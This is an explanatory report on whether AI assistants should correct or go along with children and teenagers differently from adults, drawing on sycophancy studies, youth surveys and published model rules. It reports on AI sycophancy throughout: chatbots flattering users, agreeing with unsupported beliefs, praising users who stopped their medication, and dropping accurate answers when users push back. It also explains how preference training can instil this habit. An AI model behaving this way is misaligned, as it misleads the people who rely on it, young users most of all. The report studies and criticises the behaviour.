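# Should AI assistants challenge and defer to young users differently from adults?

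## What challenge and deference mean for a young user

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. Users are sometimes wrong about arithmetic, history or their own lives, and the assistant can then correct them, go along with them, or point them to somebody else. Developers decide much of this beforehand, through training and written rules. People disagree about whether developers should decide it differently for a child or a teenager than for an adult. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has written separate rules for users aged 13 to 17, called the Under-18 Principles.

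In this report, children are under 13, teenagers are 13 to 17, and young users are both groups. Challenge is anything an assistant does to contest what a user believes, plans or asks for, from asking a mild question or correcting an error to withholding a ready answer. Deference is going along with the user, whether or not the assistant would think the user is right. Candour is telling the user what the evidence supports, even if it is unwelcome.

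Now take a message that a user of any age might send. Nobody has answered something the user wrote to a group of friends. The user tells the assistant that all their friends secretly hate them, and asks it to agree. Here is how a reply might run at four ages:

- To a 9-year-old: "I don't think that's right. People miss messages all the time, like when they're having dinner. Waiting feels horrible, though. Can you tell a grown-up at home what happened?"
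- To a 14-year-old: "That sounds like a rotten evening. Before you decide they hate you, what else could explain nobody answering? See if you can think of three things."
- To a 17-year-old: "I don't think the silence shows that. They might be busy, or the message might not have looked like it needed an answer. Someone could be annoyed with you too, and the quickest way to find out is to ask one of them."
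- To an adult: "One unanswered message is thin evidence for that. You know these people and I don't, so if there's more to it, tell me."

None of these is a model answer. An assistant that aimed only to please could ignore the differences, agree with everyone that real friends would have answered, and tell them they deserve better.

The assistant in this case doesn't know what the friends think. It has heard only one side of the story, and its only evidence is the friends' silence, which could mean hatred or just a flat phone battery. Candour therefore means telling the user that the silence doesn't show that their friends hate them. Saying that the friends love them would be just as unsupported. The assistant can be candid and still respond warmly to the feeling. Cinoo Lee, one of the Stanford researchers who found that flattering chatbots leave adults surer they are right, says in Sparks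 (2026), *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That’s Bad for Students*, that "how someone feels is always worth acknowledging", but that the thoughts and actions that follow may not be constructive.

### Four separate choices

Whoever writes the rules for such replies has four things to settle, and arguments about age often run them together.

One question is whether to disagree at all. None of the four sample replies gives the agreement the user asked for, though the one to the 14-year-old withholds it by asking a question. An assistant could also seem to avoid the matter by answering "that sounds really hard, tell me more" and stopping there, but a user who has just asked for agreement may well take that as a yes.

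Firmness is a separate setting. It covers both how sure the reply sounds and whether the assistant maintains its view when the user writes back "no, they really do hate me". An assistant that opens with a gentle question and keeps to its view is firmer than one that opens bluntly and gives way at the second message.

An assistant also chooses whether to give the answer or make the user work for it. The 17-year-old gets a list of other explanations, while the 14-year-old has to produce one. If a student is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, the assistant can give the answer, 5, or ask what to subtract first. Pranav Khadpe, another of the Stanford researchers, compared an over-agreeable chatbot to an instructor who supplies the answer whenever a student gets stuck. An assistant can also make users work when they are right, for example by asking a student who wrote "x = 5" how they know.

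Referral, the last of these, concerns who should deal with the matter. In the examples, only the 9-year-old is told to "tell a grown-up at home". Referral can accompany candour, as it does there, or replace it. A reply that says only "talk to a trusted adult" leaves the child as sure as before that their friends hate them.

These settings don't have to go with these ages. A designer could make the adult do the work and refer the 17-year-old to a parent. So a demand that assistants "be more protective" of young users is hard to assess until somebody specifies which setting should change. It could mean disagreeing more gently, to avoid hurting them, or more firmly, to keep a bad idea from taking hold. Evidence about one setting also doesn't carry over to the others. Evidence that children learn fractions better by struggling with them, for example, would be little help in deciding how bluntly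 to contradict a lonely 9-year-old.

Content restrictions are also distinct from challenge and deference. They govern whether, and in how much detail, an assistant will discuss subjects such as sex, violence or methods of self-harm. An assistant could obey all of them and still agree with a 9-year-old that all their friends hate them, because a filter for those subjects would not catch that reply.

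Simpler wording is also distinct, though the difference is easier to miss. "People miss messages all the time" and "one unanswered message is thin evidence" make roughly the same point. But only the reply to the 17-year-old includes the possibility that a friend really is annoyed. A 9-year-old can understand "maybe someone is cross with you", so anyone who defends leaving it out has to justify being slightly less candid with the younger child.

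### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreement, praise or validation that an assistant gives to please the user, whatever the facts. Sycophancy overlaps with deference, but they are not the same. For example, an assistant that helps a 17-year-old apply for the course they have chosen is deferring, and there may be nothing wrong with that.

In most tests for sycophancy, the tester states something false and counts how often the model agrees. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a measure for cases like the unanswered message, which have no right answer to check against. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated how the chatbot behaved. The ratings sorted into three related components: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view, never questioning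 an assumption), obsequiousness (flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

Readers disliked obsequiousness, liked excitement, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. So people don't reliably object to uncritical agreement from a chatbot, even though it is the component that matters most in the case of the friends. Rehani and colleagues also found that readers who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic tended to rate it as more empathetic. In their first study, they had to drop the two items about disagreement from the analysis because the chatbots hardly ever disagreed with anyone.

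Part of the cause is how companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and has it write two answers to the same question. A person picks the better one. A second program learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and it uses those predictions to score answers. The developer then adjusts the assistant towards answers that score highly. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, raters choose the more agreeable one 55 times in 100. The scoring program learns to score agreeable answers slightly higher. Training the assistant hard to raise its score can then make it agreeable in nearly every reply, turning the raters' slight preference into a strong habit. Raters also judge an answer when they read it, so they don't see how the user's friendships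 are faring a week later.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) report in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* that earlier research traces sycophancy to this kind of training. The effect can be large. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because the updated model flattered users too much.

### What a constant "yes" is worth

There is a simple way to see what the user loses when the assistant always agrees. Picture 100 worries of the "my friends hate me" kind, of which 50 are true and 50 false. A fairly good judge says "yes" to 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, which makes 40 correct yeses and 10 mistaken ones. Of the 50 people who hear "yes", 40 have a true worry. Someone who started out 50% sure should therefore move to 80% on hearing it:

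0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the judge says "yes" to all 100 people, 50 of whom have a true worry, each person should still think their worry has a 50% chance of being true. A "yes" is informative only to the extent that the judge says it at different rates for true and false worries.

Real assistants fall somewhere in between. If an assistant says "yes" to 95% of true worries and 80% of false ones, its "yes" should raise a 50% belief only to about 54%. Its rare "no" is much more informative and should lower that belief to 20%, just as a "no" from the fairly good judge would. An assistant that contested everything a child believed, or told every worried user that their friends adore them, would be as uninformative as one that agreed with everything.

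An assistant that always says yes does harm when the user misjudges it. A 14-year-old who takes it for a fairly good judge goes from 50% to 80% confidence after one "yes", even though that answer carries no information. If they ask again and count the second "yes" as new evidence, they reach 94%, and a third takes them past 98%. People do ask repeatedly. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas describes being so scared of failing a chemistry test that he "kept asking ChatGPT" whether he would be OK.

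Some adults catch the problem by testing for it. In Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025, Noshin and colleagues found people giving it business ideas they knew were weak to see whether it would praise them. In effect, these users were measuring how often it says "yes" to false claims. The discussions also included people dealing with trauma or isolation who wanted affirmation and said that it helped. The calculation doesn't contradict them, because a reply can be comforting without being informative, but it does imply that someone who came for comfort shouldn't leave any surer of the facts.

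### How many young users ask

The children's media charity Common Sense Media provides the best breakdown by age in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), its March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. The survey found that 67% had used a chatbot. Among those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of the whole age group.

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
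|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (share of AI users) | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| The same, as a share of everyone that age (calculated) | 23% | 35% | 44% |
| Would ask a chatbot before any person for help with schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |

In a newer survey that asked only about free time, 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). The most popular chatbots require users to be 13, so their terms of service exclude the 9-year-old with the unanswered message, even though users that age are common.

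Figures for teenagers' emotional use of chatbots vary widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots but only 12% had done so for emotional support or advice. NPR reports a survey by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, in which nearly two-thirds of students used chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship or in moments of stress or loneliness. Those students may not be representative of students nationally, because they came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity (The Jed Foundation, *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

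Wording probably explains much of the rest. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about an ignored message might report having "discussed personal problems" but not having sought "emotional support". The question closest to this case comes from a survey of 39,761 Ontario students in Grades 4 to 12. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships, according to Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students found that about 1 in 5*. It seems fair to guess that between a fifth and a third of young users have brought an assistant a problem like this.

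Pew Research Center found in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) that about one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, which is close to its figure of 12% for teenagers. Since teenagers are not much more likely to seek this support, a case for treating young users differently has to rest on what they do with the answers.

When Common Sense Media asked young people whom they would turn to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% named a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% named a chatbot. The young users most likely to believe that everyone hates them are therefore also more likely than others to take that belief to a chatbot before a person.

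### Four positions

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how the assistant should respond to the message. One position is that it should be equally candid with users of every age, so that the 9-year-old and the adult learn the same thing about the evidence in different words. A second is that it should challenge younger users more, with more questions, more correction and fewer ready answers, because they are less able to catch a bad answer themselves. A third is that safety comes first, so the assistant should hand the matter to a parent, teacher or counsellor rather than argue with a child. A fourth is that latitude should grow with maturity, so that the 9-year-old gets a good deal of direction and the 17-year-old gets nearly the deference due to an adult.

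## The case for one standard of candour at every age

A single standard of candour requires that what an assistant tells people is true whatever their age, and that it is equally ready to disagree with them. Suppose the 9-year-old and the adult with the unanswered message compare their replies. Under this standard, the words and perhaps the examples will differ, but no claim in one reply will contradict the other, and the assistant will have disagreed with both of them or with neither. An assistant that never told a child anything false, but let a child's mistakes pass when it would have corrected an adult's, would meet only the first requirement.

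Someone who holds this view can accept other differences in how an assistant treats young users and adults. The assistant may have a 14-year-old work out an explanation that it would give an adult, as long as it provides the explanation if the 14-year-old gets stuck. It may suggest that a 9-year-old tell a grown-up at home, as long as it also answers the question.

OpenAI comes close to stating that one standard of candour should apply to teenagers and adults. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it says the principles of the Model Spec, its written rules for its models, "continue to apply to both adult and teen users". But in the same announcement it puts teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", so it does not commit to uniformity in every case. It also gives no argument there for treating ages alike, so the arguments for doing so are a reconstruction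 of what a defender could say, starting from rules that already make no mention of age.

### The rules for everyone

The "Do not lie" rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) covers untrue statements and deliberate silence about anything "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It bars even white lies that would make someone feel better. In its example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. Answering "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rule, because the model is lying to calm the user down. In the approved reply, the model sympathises, admits that it can't predict what she will do, and offers to talk about how people rebuild trust.

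Under another rule, "Don't be sycophantic", the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The approved reply praises the poem's details and mentions the syllables, while the rejected one only praises it. Even if all that praise is deserved, the rejected reply is at fault for not mentioning the syllables.

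OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. "All my friends secretly hate me" is an unsupported premise. The edition of 29 October 2026 makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). It should also be truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

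In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new edition of the Spec similar to the old in philosophy and practice. In the passages he quotes, the model should be candid about consequences but defer to the user on decisions. OpenAI faults a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that privately decides what a person really wants, which risks paternalism (steering someone's choices for their own good). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

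Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is at least as strict about lying as OpenAI's document. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, such as saying one likes a disappointing present. Claude may put an unwelcome truth tactfully, but should not replace it with something nicer. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI writes rules of action. A defender of uniform candour might prefer Anthropic's approach, on the grounds that an honest person doesn't start lying because the listener is a child. However, many otherwise honest people do tell children that the tooth fairy is real.

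OpenAI's honesty rules are also only defaults. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An assistant that softened the facts because a user's spelling looked childish would be drifting in this way. But OpenAI groups its Under-18 Principles with the hard rules that users and developers can't override, and instructions with higher authority prevail over those with lower authority. An openly declared safeguard for teenagers should therefore override the default of truthfulness if the two ever conflicted.

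### Why age should make no difference

The moral argument is that lying to a 9-year-old wrongs them as much as lying to an adult. A liar uses someone's trust to give them a false belief, and that person would object if they knew. The wrong may be greater for a child, who has fewer ways of finding out.

That supports the first part of the position, "don't deceive", better than the second, "disagree just as readily". A doctor who discusses the odds of survival with a sick child's parents, and tells the child only what will happen on Tuesday, may not have lied to anyone. To get from the first part to the second, a defender also needs a duty to speak up. The strength of that duty usually depends on what the listener needs to know, which could vary with age. OpenAI's rule about silence helps, because leaving a false belief uncorrected can amount to withholding something that matters, but the rule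 doesn't settle which information matters to which listeners.

A more practical argument is that sycophancy harms adults too, so developers should fix it for everybody. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes how people on Reddit compared replies from a flattering ChatGPT update, which OpenAI withdrew. In these replies, the chatbot told users who said they had stopped taking their medication things like "I am so proud of you". The problem is not limited to that update. Axios also mentions Anthropic research in which assistants sometimes abandoned an accurate answer for a wrong one after the user questioned it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a later Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

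Adults are also most of the people at risk. According to the Pew Research Center, they are almost as likely as teenagers to use chatbots for emotional support. The United States has roughly twelve adults for every teenager, so about ten adults use chatbots this way for each teenager who does. A remedy for teenagers alone would miss around 90% of these users.

This is a strong reason to improve the default, but it doesn't rule out doing something extra for young users. In an invented example, flattery leads 10 in 100 adults and 20 in 100 teenagers to fall out with a friend over nothing, and a better default halves both figures. The teenagers' risk is then 10 in 100, the same as the adults' risk before the change. Anyone who thought that risk was worth fixing for adults should think the same for teenagers. The argument for uniformity therefore depends on whether the two groups really differ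 like this, which experiments would have to test.

One standard also works when the assistant doesn't know the user's age. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language. The update covered people using ChatGPT without signing in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A 9-year-old on a shared laptop could benefit from it without anyone learning their age. This matters most for children, because the Under-18 Principles start at 13, and a child excluded by the terms of service has a strong reason to give a false age. A uniform standard also prevents errors in the age check from making the assistant less candid, as they could if candour depended on age.

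The remaining argument is a prediction about companies. Suppose a developer adopts a strict standard of candour for young users and a separate one for adults. Complaints made on behalf of children tend to attract attention, but they would put pressure only on the standard for young users. Training on people's preferences would still make the adult assistant more inclined to agree, and the developer would face less pressure to correct this. Under a single standard, parents' complaints about flattery would benefit adult users too.

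The October update does show that a company can change how much its assistant flatters one group and not another. OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model on its paid Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Paying users don't necessarily get more flattery, since their model may have flattered less to begin with. Separate standards could also have the opposite effect to what the argument predicts. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would give the under-18 experience to anyone whose age it wasn't confident about, so some adults get the rules for teenagers. Without an example of an adult standard that slackened after a company split it from the one for minors, this argument deserves much less weight than the others.

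### When the same sentence means different things

The strongest objection is that people don't all understand the same sentence in the same way. An adult who reads "the vet put your dog to sleep" understands that the dog is dead, but a 5-year-old may wait for it to wake up. The sentence is accurate in its ordinary adult sense, yet it leaves the child with a false belief. An assistant that gave every user the same sentences would therefore be candid with some and mislead others.

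A defender of a single standard can reply that using simpler words for a child changes only the delivery, which the standard allows to vary. An assistant can tell a child that the vet gave the dog medicine so that it would die without hurting, and the child then knows what an adult would know. I think almost anyone would accept this reply where only vocabulary differs.

Firmness is harder to treat as mere delivery. Go back to the unanswered message, and suppose that before the silence there was a 5% chance that the friends hated the user. Suppose also that people ignore 60% of messages from someone they hate and 30% of messages from someone they like. After one unanswered message, the chance has risen to about 10%:

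0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.095

Suppose a user thinks someone hates them because of one unanswered message, and the evidence supports a probability of about 10%. A candid reply should leave the user with roughly that estimate, whatever their age. An adult might reach it after reading "one unanswered message is thin evidence for that". A 9-year-old might take the same words to mean "maybe they do" and come away 50% sure. To bring the child down to 10%, the assistant may have to write "I don't think that's right", which sounds more definite. Both replies are true, but the assistant has to disagree more firmly with the child to give both users the same picture of the evidence. "They don't hate you" would be firmer still, but it would go beyond what the assistant knows.

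Leaving things out raises a similar problem. The reply to the 17-year-old mentioned that one friend might have been annoyed. A 9-year-old might take that as proof that they had been right all along, so the detail, though true, would leave them with a less accurate picture. OpenAI's test of what would "materially change" a user's understanding can therefore permit an omission for one user and forbid it for another. But an assistant could use this reasoning to excuse almost any convenient omission. A useful check is to imagine the child reading the older user's reply. If the child would feel tricked, the assistant left out too much.

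The reply about delivery works only if candour means giving people an equally accurate understanding, rather than the same statements with the same firmness. That meaning is more sensible, but it weakens the argument about age checks, because an assistant that has to predict how someone will take a sentence would do better if it knew whether they were 9 or 39.

The assistant wouldn't necessarily need a date of birth, though. An adult who is still learning English could also misunderstand "put to sleep", and some 12-year-olds read better than some adults. The assistant can write plainly for everyone, notice from the next message that a user has misunderstood, or ask them to explain the point back. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 Spec already has a section on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer, and the same clues could also help show what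 they understand. This would still fail for a child who misunderstands and never sends another message.

Pretending is a further difficulty, because OpenAI lets users ask for things that aren't true. In one of its examples, the assistant makes up government statistics for a user's satirical article. OpenAI doesn't count this as lying, since the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Now suppose a user writes "pretend you agree that my friends hate me". An adult will probably remember afterwards that the agreement was pretence. If a 9-year-old doesn't, the same permission has left the child with a false belief. A defender of one standard can keep the same rule for both users, but the assistant would have to apply it differently, refusing the child a game it would play with the adult.

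If a 6-year-old asks whether the tooth fairy is real, better delivery doesn't help, because no choice of words will both tell the truth and leave the belief intact. The assistant could decline to answer and suggest asking at home, which fits OpenAI's ranking of refusal above any kind of lie. But an adult who asked would get a plain "no", so the assistant would be less ready to disagree with the child than with the adult. A strict defender of one standard has to accept the plain "no" for the 6-year-old as well, and explain to the parents why a chatbot told their child.

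## The case for challenging younger users more

Someone can believe that adults and teenagers deserve equal honesty and still want an assistant to push back harder when the user is young. On this view, a 14-year-old is still learning to doubt frightening thoughts, and an assistant that soothes them every time deprives them of practice. An adult loses less from the same soothing reply because they have mostly learned the skill already.

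Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, make this case most fully in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*. Their position paper sets out an argument and a design for a system, but they haven't built the system or tried it on anyone.

### From soothing replies to lost practice

The main example from Jiao and colleagues resembles the unanswered message. An anxious teenager using an assistant makes a sweeping, bleak claim about their friendships. In response A, the assistant sympathises with the feeling but doesn't question the belief. In response B, it asks what the evidence is and suggests that the teenager may have misread the situation. The researchers say adult raters consistently prefer A because it sounds kind, while B can sound dismissive. The raters never find out whether, six months later, the teenager copes alone or keeps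 coming back for reassurance.

Training on those choices then teaches the assistant to echo users' feelings, which Jiao and colleagues call affective sycophancy.

Jiao and colleagues think an assistant that agrees with upset teenagers deprives them of practice in reappraisal, which means changing how you feel about an event by reconsidering what it means. On their account, people learn to do this, and to sit through a conflict with a friend, by repeatedly facing stress they can manage. A teenager who feels better because the assistant agreed has missed that practice, and will need the assistant again next time. They contrast this with calculators, which they say do people's sums without stopping them from learning arithmetic. Some teachers may dispute that comparison, since they keep calculators away from 7-year-olds.

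### The proposed remedy

Jiao and colleagues want developers to change the training itself. Their design, which they call a Stoic Architecture, has three parts. One is a penalty, which the developer subtracts from the reward (the score that training tries to raise):

R = R_helpful − λ · max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ)

Here x is the user's message and y is the reply. E is a program that converts a text's emotional tone into a list of numbers, and Jiao and colleagues suggest one trained on 124 million tweets. The function sim compares the two lists, giving 1 when the tones match completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The threshold τ is how much matching the assistant is allowed without a penalty, and λ sets how heavily any matching above that is penalized. The suggested values are τ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1.

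If a sad message and a sad reply have a similarity of 0.8, the reply is 0.5 over the threshold and loses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of reward. Replies with a similarity of 0.2 or −0.5 both lose no reward, so the assistant gains nothing extra by answering a sad message with jokes or scorn.

Even a perfect match is penalized by only 0.07. Jiao and colleagues don't specify the scale of R_helpful, so it is unclear whether that is a large penalty. If echoing a user's sadness raised the helpfulness score by 0.1, the assistant would still score higher overall by echoing it.

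The second part replaces human raters with an AI judge that compares pairs of replies using two written principles. Under the objectivity principle, the judge favours replies that separate feelings from facts and marks down any that treat a distorted thought as reality. Under the agency principle, it favours replies that help users solve a problem themselves over those that hand them a solution or comfort them unconditionally. Both principles come from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps people test their gloomy thoughts against the evidence.

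The third part is a classifier that estimates how agitated a user is from signs such as catastrophic language, hopelessness and repeated requests for reassurance. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the assistant switches from its usual warmth to a neutral style, without emotional adjectives or unconditional validation. Jiao and colleagues would set the threshold low because they would rather the assistant be too neutral with a user who is fine than soothe one who is spiralling.

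"All my friends secretly hate me" would probably trigger the neutral style. The sample reply to the 14-year-old began "That sounds like a rotten evening", and the assistant would have to drop "rotten". A stoic reply might be: "One message has gone unanswered. What else could explain that? What happened the last time you saw them?" If the 14-year-old then planned to miss school to avoid everyone, the assistant would follow the agency principle and ask what they had already tried, rather than reassure them or help with the excuse note.

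This assistant disagrees more and makes the user do more of the work. It is also firmer, since Jiao and colleagues want it to correct misunderstandings even when the user resists. Someone could want these three changes without wanting the assistant to be less warm.

None of the three parts mentions age. The formula has no term for it, and the classifier would respond to a distraught 40-year-old the same way as to a distraught minor. Jiao and colleagues bring up age when they ask regulators to require such standards for minors.

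### Matching a feeling and agreeing with a belief

The penalty applies to emotional tone, which is a poor guide to whether a reply supports a false belief. Here are four possible replies to the unanswered message, with invented similarity scores:

| Reply | Similarity | Penalty | Agrees that the friends hate the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's awful. No wonder you're miserable, they clearly hate you." | 0.8 | 0.05 | Yes |
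| "That's awful, and I'm sorry. But one unanswered message doesn't show that they hate you." | 0.8 | 0.05 | No |
| "Yes, that is correct." | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |
| "You're so right! Go and find the amazing friends you deserve!" | −0.4 | 0 | Yes |

The second reply is kind and candid, yet it loses as much reward as the first. The last two agree with the user and lose none. An AI judge applying the objectivity principle should catch those two, because it evaluates what a reply claims. A developer could therefore keep the two principles, drop the penalty, and still achieve most of what Jiao and colleagues want.

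There is some experimental evidence that warmth makes models less reliable, though. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on real conversations after rewriting the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. The warm models made about 7 percentage points more errors than the originals on ordinary questions. The difference was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, and about 12 when the user expressed an emotion as well. Sadness made the warm models worse, while anger and happiness had no clear effect.

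Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to be cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So training can produce warmth and false agreement together, even though they are different things, and a cooler style needn't reduce accuracy. That gives Jiao and colleagues some support. But the questions had checkable answers, such as medical facts. Nothing in the tests depended on the user's age, so a sad adult would have the same problem with these models as a sad teenager.

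### What raters prefer

Jiao and colleagues are probably right that the raters are adults. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, reports that OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model. Of these, 75% were under 35 and 90% had a degree, so few can have been under 18. The survey found no such details for GPT-4.

Their claim about what these adults prefer is weaker, because they cite no experiment in which raters chose between replies like A and B. For the general point, they rely on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 comparisons between replies. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, but they were also more likely to prefer a truthful one. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred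 by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also showed people replies to 266 common misconceptions. People usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The scoring program for one of Anthropic's models rated the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, but usually rated an explained correction above the agreeable reply. Training might therefore preserve a reply like "One unanswered message doesn't show that, because people miss messages all the time" but not "that's wrong."

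Jiao and colleagues also overstate one result when they report that sycophancy tends to rise if a developer generates many replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects, and two of their measures of sycophancy fell.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between replies. When two replies differed in how far they agreed with the user, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third, according to the published figures. This preference was often strongest when the user was right, and in those cases it is reasonable for a rater to prefer agreement.

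The collections differed most on mistaken claims about morals or relationships, perhaps the category closest to the unanswered message. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In a collection from paid annotators in five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. So some raters do seem to prefer Response A, but a developer can find others who don't.

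None of this compares adult raters with teenage ones. If teenagers also prefer A, hiring them as raters wouldn't help, and the problem would be training on what people like at all.

An AI judge could have the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then picked 20 values likely to cause sycophancy and trained copies of a small model on schemes that promoted either each value or its opposite. Models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained to promote the opposites. For supportiveness alone, the gap was 6 percentage points. The objectivity principle explicitly requires the judge to mark down distorted thoughts, so it should reduce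 inappropriate agreement, but effects of this size would leave most of it in place.

Their tests of 14 larger models are closer to the running case. The models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it. A user who asks the assistant to agree that their friends hate them presumably seems closed to disagreement. Putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. Describing a young user to the assistant might therefore make it challenge them less, even if the developer intended the opposite.

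### Difficulties that help and difficulties that don't

The idea that struggle is good for teenagers rests largely on research into "desirable difficulties", a term the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced in 1994. These are conditions that make practice harder or slower but help people remember more later. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) lists four: spreading study out over time, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice, and testing yourself instead of rereading. In one experiment, people learned formulas for the volumes of different solids. A week later, those who had mixed the formulas during practice solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one formula at a time.

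People also remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if someone shows it to them. This is the closest research finding to the case of an assistant that asks what to subtract from both sides of 3x + 5 = 20 before giving the answer.

People also misjudge which kind of practice works. In a study of learning painters' styles, most participants believed they had learned better by seeing one artist's pictures in a row, but most had done better with the artists mixed. This supports Jiao and colleagues' argument by showing that learners' satisfaction can be a bad measure of what they learned, so an assistant trained on satisfaction could make the same mistake.

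But the experiments that Bjork and Bjork describe tested memory, movement and recognizing categories. They didn't test calming down after a quarrel or learning from an assistant that contradicts the user. Jiao and colleagues extend the idea to emotion by analogy. The analogy may be right, since testing a gloomy thought is a skill and skills generally improve with practice, but the experiments don't show that it is.

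This research also doesn't show that young people need difficulty more than adults do. In one of the few experiments with children, 8- and 12-year-olds threw beanbags at a target they couldn't see as they threw. At both ages, those who had practised at varied distances later beat those who had practised only at the distance used in the test. The Bjorks also advise adult learners to vary their practice, and *Introducing desirable difficulties into practice and instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) extends that advice to one's students and children. On its own, the research is a reason to make everyone work a little harder.

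Jiao and colleagues' argument for a difference by age also depends on their claim that adolescence is a critical period in which friction with other people trains the brain's capacity for self-control. They cite no study that tests this claim. They plan to evaluate their design with expert ratings of 500 pairs of replies, then with simulated users, and finally in a trial with adolescents, to measure whether young people get better at reappraisal. Because the plan includes no adult comparison group, a successful trial would show that the design helps teenagers, but not that it helps them more than it would help adults.

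Difficulty doesn't help a learner who lacks the knowledge to succeed, and Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, calls such difficulty undesirable. A 14-year-old can probably think of three reasons why nobody answered a message. A 9-year-old might think of none, and take that as proof. If so, the younger child needs fewer open questions and more help, such as an example to start from. Challenging younger users more therefore can't mean making the task harder the younger they are.

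### The survey of 666 people

As evidence that AI is already weakening people's thinking, Jiao and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. It comes from Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom. Nobody in the sample was under 17, and 110 people were aged 17 to 25. Almost half of all participants had doctorates.

The survey also measured critical thinking by asking people about their own habits, such as how often they compare several sources. Someone who thinks carefully might rate themselves lower than someone who doesn't. Even in the corrected version of the article, Gerlich reports the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.68 in one place and −0.49 in another. The discrepancy is large, since squaring these figures means AI use would statistically account for 46% of the variation in critical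 thinking in the first case and 24% in the second.

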